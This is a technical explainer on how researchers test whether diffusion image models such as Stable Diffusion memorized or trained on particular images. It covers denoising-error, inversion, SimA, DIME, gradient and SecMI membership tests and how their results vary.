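# What inverting diffusion models reveals about memorized training data

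## How diffusion models work, and what inversion and memorization mean

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all work this way. Their developers train them on huge collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the open web. Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, was trained on 160 million images.

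Artists, photographers and the people in the pictures have reason to ask whether a given image was in the training set, and whether the model can reproduce it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered near-identical copies of more than a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen. Many developers keep their training sets secret, so outsiders often have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour. These tests reuse the calculations that train and run the model.

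### Adding noise and taking it away

Training starts from a clean image x_0, which is just an array of numbers. The training program picks a timestep t at random, usually between 1 and 1,000, draws an array ε of Gaussian noise in the same shape as the image, and mixes the two:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

a_t follows a fixed schedule that falls from 1 at timestep 0 to almost 0 at the last timestep, T. When a_t is 0.81, the mixture has 0.9 parts image to about 0.44 parts noise, and the picture is grainy but readable. When a_t is 0.01, the mixture has 0.1 parts image to about 0.995 parts noise, and the picture looks like static to a person.

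The network f receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared gap between the true noise and the prediction:

L = ‖ε − f(x_t, t)‖²

This gap is the denoising error. Training reduces its average over all training images, timesteps and fresh draws of noise. Because the weights are adjusted only on the training images, those images may end up with a slightly lower error than comparable images outside the set. Most tests of whether an image was in the training data use this difference.

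A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the image, because the mixing formula can run the other way:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · f(x_t, t)) / √a_t

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains that, for an ideal network, this clean prediction is an average of all the images that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by how probable each one is. At high noise, almost any image could have produced the input, so the average is blurry. As the noise falls, fewer images remain plausible and the prediction becomes more detailed.

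Generation starts from pure noise, x_T, and repeats one move: estimate the clean image, then step to a slightly lower noise level. The original method, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models), adds a little fresh randomness at each step. A later sampler, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), leaves it out:

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · f(x_t, t)

This is the mixing formula again, with the network's estimates in place of the true image and the true noise. The sampler can skip timesteps, and 50 steps are often enough. Since nothing random enters after the start, a given starting noise always leads to the same image. With DDPM, many different random histories can lead to the same image, so there is no unique starting point to recover.

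### Prompts, guidance and the compressed space

A text-to-image model has one more input. A text encoder, such as CLIP (a network that learned to match pictures with captions), turns the prompt into vectors, and the denoising network receives them alongside x_t and t. During training the program drops the caption from some examples at random, so the same network also learns to denoise without a prompt. At generation time classifier-free guidance combines the prediction made with prompt c and the one made with no prompt, ∅:

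f_g = g · f(x_t, t, c) + (1 − g) · f(x_t, t, ∅)

With the guidance scale g at 7.5, a common setting, the sampler takes 7.5 times the prompted prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the unprompted one, which amplifies the prompt's effect on the prediction.

Guidance can also exaggerate a copy. If the network's error on one training image and its caption is very low, the prompted clean prediction can match that image at the first step, when the input is pure noise, as Kim and colleagues prove for ideal predictions. The unprompted prediction at that step is close to the average of all the training data, so guidance multiplies the image's deviation from that average by g, and the later steps start from the result. Webster (2023) had already found, in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, that captions that trigger copies tend to give a sharp picture after a single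 step, while ordinary captions give a blur.

Stable Diffusion applies all the formulas above to a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of to its pixels. The encoder of a separate network, an autoencoder, compresses the image into this smaller array, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. The encoder smooths away fine detail, and Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* that this is one reason why small alterations to an image reveal so little about whether it was in the training set.

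Several newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Ideogram 4, use a variant called rectified flow. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (Rao and Moyer, 2026) gives the formulas. Rectified flow mixes image and noise along a straight line, x_t = t · image + (1 − t) · noise, and the network predicts the difference between the two instead of the noise. Time also runs in the opposite direction from standard diffusion models, with the clean image at t = 1. Tests written for noise prediction therefore have to be rewritten for these models.

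### Three meanings of "inversion"

Noise inversion works backward from an image to the starting noise that would generate it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, state the general problem for any generator F as finding the code z for which F(z) comes closest to the given picture. With DDIM, one can rearrange the sampling step to go from the clean image back to noise. Computing x_t this way requires the network's prediction at x_t, which is not yet known, so DDIM inversion uses the prediction at x_{t−1} instead. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found that this substitution is least accurate in the first steps, nearest the clean image, even with 1,000 steps. They also found that methods that regenerate the picture well can still recover the wrong starting noise. Photo editors routinely invert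 pictures that no model trained on, so finding a starting noise that returns an image does not by itself indicate that the image was in the training data.

Input search has the looser goal of finding any input that makes the model produce a given image. The input might be a starting noise, a prompt or a text embedding (the vectors that represent a prompt), and an input that produces a training image is called a trigger. The methods come from image editing. *Difference Inversion* (2025) contrasts DDIM inversion with Textual Inversion, which tunes the vectors of special text tokens, and with PEZ, which searches for a readable prompt. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, adapted the idea to copying. They fit a distribution of starting noises that all lead to the target image, then measure how far it is from ordinary Gaussian noise.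 If the distance is small, ordinary use of the model could well produce the image.

Model inversion is the most unusual use of the word "inversion" because it starts without an image and tries to recover training data from the model. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, reports that such attacks usually recover representative examples or part of the training set, and rarely all of it. Rao and Moyer treat determining whether an image was in the training set as a sub-task of model inversion. Nasr and colleagues use "inversion" for recovering typical examples of a class and "extraction" for recovering the training images themselves. "Extraction" is the clearer word for getting a near copy of a training image out of a model without giving it that image as input.

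### Members, extractable images and memorized images

A member is an image that was in the model's training set, and a non-member is any other image. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether an image is a member. Membership depends only on the training data, so an image can be a member even if the model never produces anything like it.

Nasr and colleagues define an image x as extractable if an efficient algorithm that does not receive x can make the model produce an image x̂ whose distance from x is at most a threshold δ. They measure distance as the square root of the average squared difference between the two images' pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and set δ to 0.15 for Stable Diffusion. For comparison, re-saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The algorithm must not receive x because otherwise anyone could invert an arbitrary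 photograph to noise, regenerate it and claim to have extracted it.

Under their strict definition, a memorized image must be extractable and have at most k training images within δ of it. The limit k is there because a model should reproduce a picture that makes up a tenth of its training data. Copying is harder to justify when k is a small fraction of the data, though a small fraction can still include many images. For example, a hundred duplicates among Stable Diffusion's 160 million images make up less than one in a million.

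Many researchers use "memorized" more loosely, for any training image that some input makes the model reproduce almost exactly, however many duplicates the image has. This broader sense is more useful for testing a single image, but it drops the condition that the algorithm must work without x. For instance, the search by Ma and colleagues starts from the target image. A strong result from that search shows that a trigger exists and roughly how ordinary it is, but not whether someone without the image could find it.

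### How close is a copy?

All of this depends on how distance is measured, and pixel distance is unreliable. When Nasr and colleagues used a strict cut-off of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, it flagged almost only blue skies and green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image but was not a copy. Another generated image was a real copy even though it was 0.07 from its original, and nearly every other training image was more than 0.2 away from it. They therefore switched to a relative rule, which compares the distance to the nearest training image with the average distance to the 50 nearest.

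Researchers usually check larger images for copying with SSCD, a network trained to detect copies. It turns each image into a vector, and the SSCD similarity of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for identical images. Researchers commonly count a similarity above 0.7 as replication. *Finding NeMo* (2024) applies that cut-off to the highest-scoring of ten generations per prompt.

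The cut-off is a convention, and MemBench, a collection of prompts that trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, uses 0.5 instead. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) object that such cut-offs are given without an error rate, so they measured one. They generated pictures from 2,365 captions whose training images the model had not memorized, and only one picture scored above 0.5 against the training image for its caption. This suggests that the MemBench cut-off is fairly strict.

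Comparing an output with random images works far worse. A caption describes its source image, so the output resembles that image more than a random one even when the model hasn't copied it. When Majhi and Bagchi ranked images this way, they got 596 false discoveries among the same 2,365 controls. They instead measure how similar the outputs of ordinary captions are to their own source images (the median is 0.052) and flag only images whose similarity is unusually high compared with that baseline. This flags 36 of the 61 MemBench source images they could still retrieve, while the 0.5 rule flags 39. By pixel distance, the model copied only 5 of the 61, so the number of images counted as memorized in the same model ranges from 5 to 39 depending on the measure.

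Part of that spread comes from partial copies. Webster separated exact copies from what he called template verbatims, in which the model reproduces a training image largely intact but fixed regions vary. These typically come from product photographs that exist in many versions, such as one room shown with a dozen carpet colours. Recognizing such a copy requires finding the matching training image and masking the part that changes. Deduplication, the removal of repeated images before training, also misses templates because it treats photographs that differ only in the carpet as different images. Webster still found templates in Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had deduplicated its training data.

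Template labels deserve some suspicion. *Finding NeMo* labels a prompt on Webster's list an exact copy if its best similarity exceeds 0.7 and a template otherwise. But *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports that a considerable portion of Webster's 500 candidate prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce nothing, and that many give degraded or unrelated pictures. The template category therefore includes those failures too.

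Checking each prompt against a single source image can miss copies. When Majhi and Bagchi compared Stable Diffusion 2's outputs for each prompt with that prompt's presumed source image, they confirmed no copies, although 1,184 of 1,576 outputs copied some image on the candidate list. When they compared each prompt's outputs with all the candidates, they flagged 189 of 197 prompts. Later models may reproduce only parts of a memorized image. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes a template that Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduces whole, though an output still had recognizable elements of it, such as a person in a specific pose.

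### Two hard cases

Stable Diffusion produces a recognizable picture of Obama when given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama". Nasr and colleagues found that the four nearest training images are each more than 0.3 away, twice the threshold for a copy, so the picture does not count as extracted under their definition. The model has learned a face from many photographs without reproducing any one of them. A photographer whose portrait of Obama was in the training data could not point to this output as a copy, and the output is weak evidence that the portrait was used. Obama could still object to a model generating new pictures of him, a harm that Nasr and colleagues concede their definition leaves out.

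Duplicate images make membership hard to define. Nasr and colleagues trained models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and tried to tell, for each image, which models had trained on it. The images on which their attack did worst were all duplicates. If one copy was left out and another stayed in, the model had still trained on the same picture, so the correct label, "non-member", applied only to the left-out file. Nasr and colleagues call membership ill-defined in such cases. Duplicates are common on the web, where one photograph may appear on a dozen sites. An owner usually wants to know whether the developer used any copy of the picture, so a test should treat all near-duplicates as one item. Extractability is not affected in the same way, because a generated near copy counts whichever duplicate it came from, and the number k accounts for the duplicates.

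### Scoring a test

A membership test gives each image a score and calls it a member if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. A looser threshold raises both. The area under the curve of TPR against FPR (AUC) summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

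A test with a higher AUC can be less useful to an auditor. A test that scores one member in ten above every non-member, and the rest no differently from non-members, has an AUC of only 0.55, but at an FPR of 1% it finds about 11% of the members. A test with an AUC of 0.70, where the scores of members and non-members form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, finds about 6% at the same FPR. The first test is better for accusing a developer of using a picture, which is why researchers report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, often 1% or 0.1%. The number of non-members limits how low that FPR can be, since one false alarm among 500 non-members is already 0.2%.

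A test with a low FPR can also be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 images, of which 100 are members, using a test with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 70 members and 99 non-members, so 59% of the flagged images are non-members. This share is called the false discovery rate. Majhi and Bagchi hold it at 5% in their audit because an auditor who screens a long list needs to know how many of the flags to believe.

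### What the auditor can reach

Surveys sort tests by how much access the tester has to the model. In *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a black-box tester gets only finished images, a gray-box tester can also read the network's intermediate predictions at each timestep, and a white-box tester has full access, including the weights. *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (2026) uses the same three levels. White-box access is normal for open models such as Stable Diffusion. Commercial image services typically return only the finished image, as Qi and colleagues point out, so gray-box tests can't be run on them.

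These labels don't fully specify what a tester can control or know. Nasr and colleagues let a black-box tester choose the prompt but not the random seed. One of Webster's black-box methods also sets the number of sampling steps, a control that Midjourney offered its users. Nasr and colleagues assume that the tester knows the captions of some training images, but an artist who finds a drawing in a scraped dataset may not know what text the scraper stored with it.

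### The order of the tests

The first step in checking whether a model was trained on an image is to search the training data for it, which takes little effort if the data is public. Stable Diffusion's is, and finding the image there proves membership without any test of the model. If the developer keeps the data secret, an auditor who can run the network on images of their choice would start by measuring the denoising error, which takes one pass through the network for each draw of noise. The next test is noise inversion followed by regeneration, which takes about a hundred passes if each uses 50 steps.

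Input search is even slower because it runs an optimization for every image and needs gradients, which require access to the model's weights. Extraction without a candidate image is the slowest. Nasr and colleagues generated 500 images per prompt, which would require 25,000 passes at 50 steps each. Webster reduced the computation by first scoring every caption with a single pass, then doing further work only on the suspicious ones.

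An auditor of a closed service cannot do most of this. The auditor can only request many pictures using the image's likely caption and compare them with the original by SSCD, or reword the caption and check whether the outputs stay close to the original, as Qi and colleagues do.

The denoising error is evidence of whether the developer used the picture, while a trigger or an extracted copy is evidence of whether the model reproduces it. Ma and colleagues found that an image can show strong evidence of one and weak evidence of the other. If the complaint is that the model reproduces a picture, it is still worth searching for a trigger even if the denoising error is unremarkable.

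## Measuring how well a model denoises a given image

The simplest membership test, the loss threshold attack, measures the candidate image's denoising error at one timestep with one random draw of noise. If the error is below a threshold, the test labels the image a member of the training set. Gray-box access is enough to run it.

To set the threshold, the auditor needs pictures that the developer cannot have trained on, such as photographs taken after the model's release. With 1,000 of them, the auditor can place the threshold so that only ten have a lower error, which gives an FPR of about 1% for pictures of that kind. The number of members the test then finds depends on how much lower their errors are. Working out what a perfectly trained network would do helps explain why members should have lower errors.

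### The ideal denoiser

An ideal network's clean prediction is a weighted average of images, and Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, derive the weights for a finite training set x_1, …, x_n. Fix a timestep and a noisy input g. Any training image could have produced g with the right noise. For image x_i that noise is (g − √a_t · x_i) / √(1 − a_t). The network must give a single answer for g, so its loss there is a sum over the training images. Each term is the squared distance between the network's answer and the noise that image would have needed, weighted by how probable that noise is. The answer that minimizes a weighted sum of squares is the weighted mean. Converted from noise back into images, the ideal clean prediction is

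x̂_0 = r_1 · x_1 + r_2 · x_2 + … + r_n · x_n

r_i = exp(−‖g − √a_t · x_i‖² / (2(1 − a_t))) / S

where S is the sum of the numerators over all training images, so that the weights add up to 1. When there is little noise, nearly all the weight goes to the training image closest to g.

A simple example shows how this affects the denoising error. Suppose each "image" is a single number and the training set consists of 0 and 10. If we ignore the factor √a_t, the noisy input is just the candidate plus noise. At a noise level of 1, adding noise of 0.5 shifts the member 0 to 0.5. The weight on 10 is then about e^−45 times the weight on 0, so the clean prediction is almost exactly 0 and the error is close to zero. The same noise shifts the non-member 5 to 5.5, which is slightly closer to 10 than to 0. The weight on 10 is now about 148 (e^5) times the weight on 0, so the prediction is 9.93, almost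 5 away from the candidate.

At a noise level of 10, the same draw is ten times as large. It shifts the member 0 to 5, halfway between the training points, so the prediction is 5 and the error is 5. It shifts the non-member 5 to 10, where the prediction is 6.22 and the error is 1.22, so the member now has the larger error. Under heavy noise, the ideal prediction moves toward the mean of the training data, so any candidate near that mean gets a low error whether or not it is a member.

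### Why the signal is weaker in real networks

A network that behaved like this would be a poor image generator, because it could only output training images. Real networks generalize, so after training on many photographs, they can clean up an unfamiliar photograph nearly as well as one from the training set. In the toy case, a network that treated every number between 0 and 10 as equally plausible would return 5.5 for the input 5.5, which is only half a unit from the candidate. Generalization therefore leaves a much smaller difference for the test to detect.

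The ideal denoiser separates members from non-members best when there is almost no noise, but real networks often fail to separate them there. Nasr and colleagues conjecture that denoising is then easy for any image, because the noisy picture is so close to the original. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, add that at very low noise the noisy training examples cluster tightly around the training images and leave the space between them empty. The network has to extrapolate there, so its predictions for non-members are erratic and can look like its predictions for members. They found timesteps below 10 unreliable for this reason.

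Do and Alabi give a third explanation. At very low noise, the ideal prediction jumps when the input crosses the midpoint between two training images, and neural networks approximate such jumps badly. In the toy case, the prediction jumps from 0 to 10 when the input crosses 5. In their experiments, the signal from networks of about 35 million parameters held fairly steady across timesteps, while the signal from Guided Diffusion, a network of about 550 million parameters, was strongest at the earliest timesteps. They suggest that the larger network comes closer to the ideal. That is plausible, but Guided Diffusion also works on much larger images than the smaller networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network size.

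### Choosing the timestep and calibrating for each image

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues measured how much the timestep matters by computing the error of every CIFAR-10 image at each of 1,000 timesteps, using 16 models that were each trained on half of the dataset. Their test worked best at timesteps from 50 to 300. In the original DDPM noise schedule, timestep 50 mixes about 0.99 parts image with 0.17 parts noise, and timestep 300 mixes 0.63 parts image with 0.78 parts noise. At timestep 100, the test found 71% of members at an FPR of 1%. The best attacks on classifiers trained on the same data found under 20% at the same FPR.

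Some pictures are harder to denoise than others for any model, so the 71% did not come from a single threshold. Suppose a picture of plain sky has an error of about 0.020 in models that did not train on it and 0.015 in models that did, and a crowded street scene has errors of 0.10 and 0.08. A threshold of 0.05 would label the sky a member of the training set and the street a non-member, regardless of which pictures the developer trained on.

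The likelihood ratio attack, which researchers first built for image classifiers, sets a separate standard for each picture. The auditor trains shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them train on the candidate picture. The auditor then computes the picture's error under each shadow model and fits one bell curve to the errors from models that trained on it and another to the rest. The picture counts as a member if the target model's error is more probable under the first curve. If the target's error on the street scene is 0.08, the picture counts as a member for this reason, even though that error is high in absolute terms.

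This calibration requires many training runs, data like the developer's and some knowledge of how the developer trained the model. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training even one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars, so nobody is likely to train 16 copies of Stable Diffusion to settle a dispute over one photograph.

Another improvement, which needs no extra training, is to average the denoising error over 20 noise draws. The error depends on which noise the auditor draws, and this randomness obscures the difference between members and non-members. Averaging shrinks the random part by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. Nasr and colleagues also averaged over the image and its mirror image, since their models had trained on both. Together these steps raised the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1% from 7% to 44%. They require 40 passes through the network per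 image instead of one.

The results depend heavily on how long the model was trained. Nasr and colleagues tested their models at several points during training and found that the share of members detected at an FPR of 1% rose from 7% to nearly 100% as image quality improved. They also found that the test detected 5% of members after the model had processed 5 million images (200 passes over its 25,000 training images) and 99% after 102 million (about 4,080 passes). OpenAI's public CIFAR-10 model was trained on 64 million, counting repeats, so the longer runs were not unusual for this dataset. Large text-to-image models are trained on each image far fewer times, and the tests in this section do much worse on them.

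The easiest members to detect were images that looked like little else in CIFAR-10. This fits the ideal denoiser, which puts all its weight on an image with no close neighbours over a wide range of noise levels, but splits its weight among neighbouring images when there are many.

### Predicted noise without added noise

Rao and colleagues' SimA test gives the network the candidate image without adding random noise, but with a timestep that indicates some noise. The score is the size of the predicted noise, ‖f(x, t)‖, and a low score suggests that the image was in the training data. Apart from a scaling factor, this score is the denoising error for a noise draw of zero.

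The predicted noise points from the weighted average of nearby training images to the input. For a member at a low timestep, the average is the member itself, so the prediction is close to zero. In the toy case at noise level 1, the predicted noise is about 0 for the member 0. It is about 4 for the non-member 4, because nearly all the weight is on the training point 0.

The test wrongly identifies 5 as a training point. Because 5 lies midway between the two training points, the weighted average is also 5 and the predicted noise is zero. Rao and colleagues expect few such false alarms among real pictures. The midpoint of two photographs is a double exposure, which an auditor would rarely be asked about. But a photograph can lie in the middle of a dense cluster of similar training photographs, where the average may be close to it by coincidence.

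DIME, Do and Alabi's test, is meant to catch this case. Imagine picking a training image at random, with the weights r_i as the probabilities. The expected squared distance between that image and the candidate splits exactly into two terms:

expected squared distance = (distance from candidate to weighted average)² + spread of the training images around that average

SimA measures the first term. Do and Alabi call the second one crowding. At noise level 1, the toy member 0 scores about 0 on both. The non-member 4 scores 16 on the first term and almost nothing on crowding. The non-member 5 scores 0 on the first term and 25 on crowding, so the sum distinguishes it from the member.

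An auditor can estimate crowding without the training set by shifting the input slightly. Moving the input from 0 to 0.1 leaves the weighted average at 0, while moving it from 5 to 5.1 raises the average from 5 to 7.3. The predicted noise is the input minus the average, divided by the noise level, so these changes affect the network's output. DIME shifts every pixel randomly up or down by a small amount and measures how much the prediction changes in the direction of the shift. The test takes one pass for the original input and one for each shift, so two passes are enough.

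Both teams tested the same public CIFAR-10 model with the same split of 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. The table gives the AUC and, after the slash, the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Test | Passes | Rao and colleagues | Do and Alabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 1 | 0.845 / 23.8% | 0.844 / 6.6% |
| SimA | 1 | 0.902 / 35.7% | 0.904 / 14.1% |
| SimA, average of 30 noisy copies | 30 | 0.924 / 44.6% | 0.920 / 16.1% |
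| DIME | 2 | – | 0.915 / 30.9% |
| DIME | 31 | – | 0.939 / 50.8% |

DIME clearly beats SimA at a low FPR, but its advantage in AUC is small. The AUCs in the two columns match to within half a percentage point, but Do and Alabi found less than half as many members at an FPR of 1% with the same tests. The choice of timestep may explain this difference. Do and Alabi chose the timestep with the highest AUC on half of the images and reported results for the other half, which they describe as stricter than the procedure in earlier work. The timestep with the best AUC may not have the best TPR at a low FPR. The safest comparison between DIME and SimA is within Do and Alabi's column, because they used the same procedure for both.

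Averaging does not always help. On Guided Diffusion, whose images are 256 by 256 pixels, Rao and colleagues found that averaging SimA over ten noisy copies cut its TPR at an FPR of 1% from 21.6% to 10.6%. They think that images this large need far more copies than they could run.

Much of DIME's highest score probably comes from over-training. On STL10-U, a set of unlabelled photographs, DIME found about 98% of members at an FPR of 1%. Do and Alabi trained that model for 18,000 steps on 10,000 images, while Rao and colleagues trained theirs for as many steps on 50,000. At the same batch size, training on a fifth of the images uses each one five times as often. SimA found 63% of members in Do and Alabi's model and 29% in Rao and colleagues' model.

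An outside auditor may also find these methods hard to tune. DIME has three settings (the timestep, the size of the nudge and the balance between its two terms), which Do and Alabi tuned on images they knew to be members or non-members of the target model's training set. SimA needs a timestep chosen in the same way. An auditor can easily collect non-members, but may have no confirmed members if the developer keeps the training set secret.

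### Agreement between neighbouring timesteps

Li, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection*, measure how closely the network's noise predictions agree. They add a tenth of the usual noise to the candidate image, start at timestep 80 and take five predictions, each ten timesteps below the last. The score is the average distance between the five predictions, and a small distance suggests that the image was in the training data. The reasoning is that the network's predictions are consistent for images it has fitted closely.

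On CIFAR-10, this test gave an AUC of 0.957 and found 28.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, using five passes. With the full amount of noise instead of a tenth, the AUC fell to 0.806 and the share of members found fell to 4.1%. Taking eight predictions instead of five lowered that share from 29.7% to 17.7%. Li and colleagues also tried the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the AUC was 0.652. At an FPR of 1%, it found 8% of members, while the plain loss threshold found 23.7%.

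### Gradients, for auditors with the weights

An auditor who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the denoising error, which measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Training uses this gradient to adjust the weights. The gradient is the product of the error and the prediction's sensitivity to each weight, so two images with equal errors can have very different gradients. It should be smaller for an image that the network has already fitted.

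Pang, Wang and colleagues turned this into a test in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model has far too many weights to compare one by one, so they compute the error at ten evenly spaced timesteps and reduce the gradient to one number per layer. They do this for images whose membership in several shadow models is known, and train a small classifier on the results. The classifier then uses the target model's gradients to predict whether an image was in that model's training data. The faster version of the test averages the ten errors and computes one gradient, while the slower one computes ten gradients and averages them. On a reimplementation of Imagen, the faster version took under two hours and the slower one nearly six.

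On a model trained for 400 passes over 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the version that needs less compute found 99.7% of members at an FPR of 1%. A classifier using the ten errors instead of the gradients found 13.8%. The likelihood ratio attack, with the same number of shadow models and the same amount of training, found 1.5%, barely better than the 1% expected from guessing. That attack does much better with longer training and more shadow models.

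The 99.7% is close to a best case. The model trained on each image 400 times, and Pang and colleagues did not randomly alter the images in that run. When they randomly mirrored images during training, as many training programs do, the gradient test's accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members fell from 99.3% to 79.3%. Stronger random distortions lowered it to about 50%, the same as guessing. The test also got worse when the shadow models trained for longer or shorter than the target, and an outsider often doesn't know how long the target trained.

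### Uneven latents in compressed models

In Stable Diffusion, the denoising error weights every coordinate of the latent equally, but a small change in one coordinate may alter many pixels of the decoded image, while the same change in another has almost no effect.

*Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) measures how much the decoder expands a small region around each image's latent. This factor, called distortion, is √det(JᵀJ), where J is the matrix of rates at which pixels change with latent coordinates. The paper approximates it using the 20 strongest directions of J. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, images with more fine detail tend to have higher distortion (correlations of 0.72 and 0.64). This pattern does not hold on CelebA, a set of aligned face photographs.

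They sorted members and non-members together into four groups by distortion and ran SimA within each group. The AUC was generally higher in the groups with higher distortion. Because they compared members with non-members of similar distortion, differences in image complexity between the two sets cannot easily explain the result. The AUC differed greatly between groups on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on CelebA, where distortion hardly varies. On ImageNet, the groups with higher distortion had higher AUC only at timesteps above about 70.

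Rao and colleagues use the same idea to improve the tests. For each image, they rank the latent coordinates by how strongly each affects the decoded picture and drop the weakest 40% before computing the score. This raised SimA's AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.891 to 0.913, while dropping a random 40% lowered it to 0.864. They also applied the filter to the loss threshold, SecMI and PIA. The last two compare the network's predictions along a path between the image and noise. The filter improved all four tests on all six datasets, raising AUC by an average of 1 to 3 percentage points per dataset.

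At an FPR of 1%, the filter's gains ranged from large to negligible. It raised SimA's TPR from 29.8% to 49.4% on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 2,500 images from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. After fine-tuning on 10,000 images from Flickr30k, a similar collection, the TPR rose only from 2.6% to 3.5%. The Flickr run had 20 training steps per image and the COCO run had 40, so the model had fitted each Flickr image less closely. The filter needs only the decoder, which is public for Stable Diffusion, so it is one of the easier improvements for an outside auditor to make.

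### Signs of an unreliable score

Pang and colleagues observed that complex training images can have higher denoising errors than simple images the model wasn't trained on, so a low error on a photograph of a white wall is weak evidence that it was in the training data. The likelihood ratio attack corrects for this, but it needs shadow models. Without them, the auditor has to find images that are about as plain as the candidate and weren't in the training data, then check whether the candidate's error is still unusually low.

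An AUC below 0.5 suggests that something other than membership is driving the scores. Rao and colleagues applied the loss threshold to the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got an AUC of 0.374, so non-members tended to have lower errors than members. Training on an image should not raise its error, so their non-members were probably easier to denoise to begin with. Li and colleagues ran the same test on the same model with COCO photographs as the non-members and got 0.639.

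Results also vary widely with the timestep and other settings. Two teams tested the loss threshold on the released Guided Diffusion model. Both used ImageNet pictures as members and pictures from ImageNetV2, a later collection built to match ImageNet, as non-members. Rao and colleagues got an AUC of 0.607 and a TPR of 6.9% at an FPR of 1%. Do and Alabi got a much better AUC, 0.806, but a much worse TPR, 1.6%. Pang and colleagues found that the best timestep differed among CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MS-COCO, so an auditor cannot assume that the value of 100 from the CIFAR-10 experiments will work best on other datasets.

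Testing an image at many timesteps and reporting only the score that most suggests membership inflates the false positive rate. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, a non-member has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. Scores at neighbouring timesteps are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 1%. The auditor should fix the timestep before scoring the candidate, or run the same search on the non-members and set the threshold from the score it selects for each one.

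## Converting an image to noise and regenerating it

The denoising error varies with the random noise added to the image. DDIM inversion avoids this by using the network's own predictions as the noise, so the same image always leads to the same noisy version. An auditor can then use the sampler to regenerate the image from that noisy version and measure how far the result is from the original. The distance tends to be smaller for images in the training set.

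### The inversion step

One inversion step takes the image from timestep t − 1 to timestep t, where there is slightly more noise. It starts by estimating the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_{t−1} − √(1 − a_{t−1}) · f(x_{t−1}, t−1)) / √a_{t−1}

It then adds noise at the level of timestep t, using the same prediction:

x_t = √a_t · x̂_0 + √(1 − a_t) · f(x_{t−1}, t−1)

Because the step uses the prediction at x_{t−1} where an exact reversal would need the one at x_t, a step up followed by a step back down misses the starting point by

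distance = k · ‖f(x_t, t) − f(x_{t−1}, t−1)‖

k = √(a_{t−1}(1 − a_t) / a_t) − √(1 − a_{t−1})

For example, suppose a single pixel has value 1 and a falls from 0.81 to 0.64 in one step, so that k is 0.24. The pixel comes back as 0.976 if the network predicts noise of 0.5 before the step and 0.6 after it, and as exactly 1 if the network predicts 0.5 both times.

*Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors accumulate over a full inversion. To see how much they matter, an auditor can repeat the inversion with twice as many steps. If the regenerated picture changes noticeably, part of its distance from the original comes from the inversion, not from training.

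Guidance can make inversion errors much larger. If the prompted prediction changes by 0.10 between two neighbouring timesteps and the unprompted one by 0.08, then at a guidance scale of 7.5 the guided prediction changes by 7.5 × 0.10 − 6.5 × 0.08 = 0.23, more than twice as much as either. If both change by 0.10, so does the guided prediction, so guidance magnifies only the difference between the two changes. At a scale of 1, the unprompted prediction drops out and this amplification disappears, but an image inverted at 1 and regenerated at 7.5 follows a different path back.

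### SecMI: stepping up and back down

Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, used the size of this error as a membership test called SecMI. The test inverts the candidate image to timestep 100 in ten jumps, takes one more step up and one back down, and measures the squared distance between the two versions of the image at timestep 100. This takes twelve passes through the network. By the formula above, this distance measures how much the network's prediction changes between two neighbouring points on the path. A small change suggests that the network has fitted the image closely.

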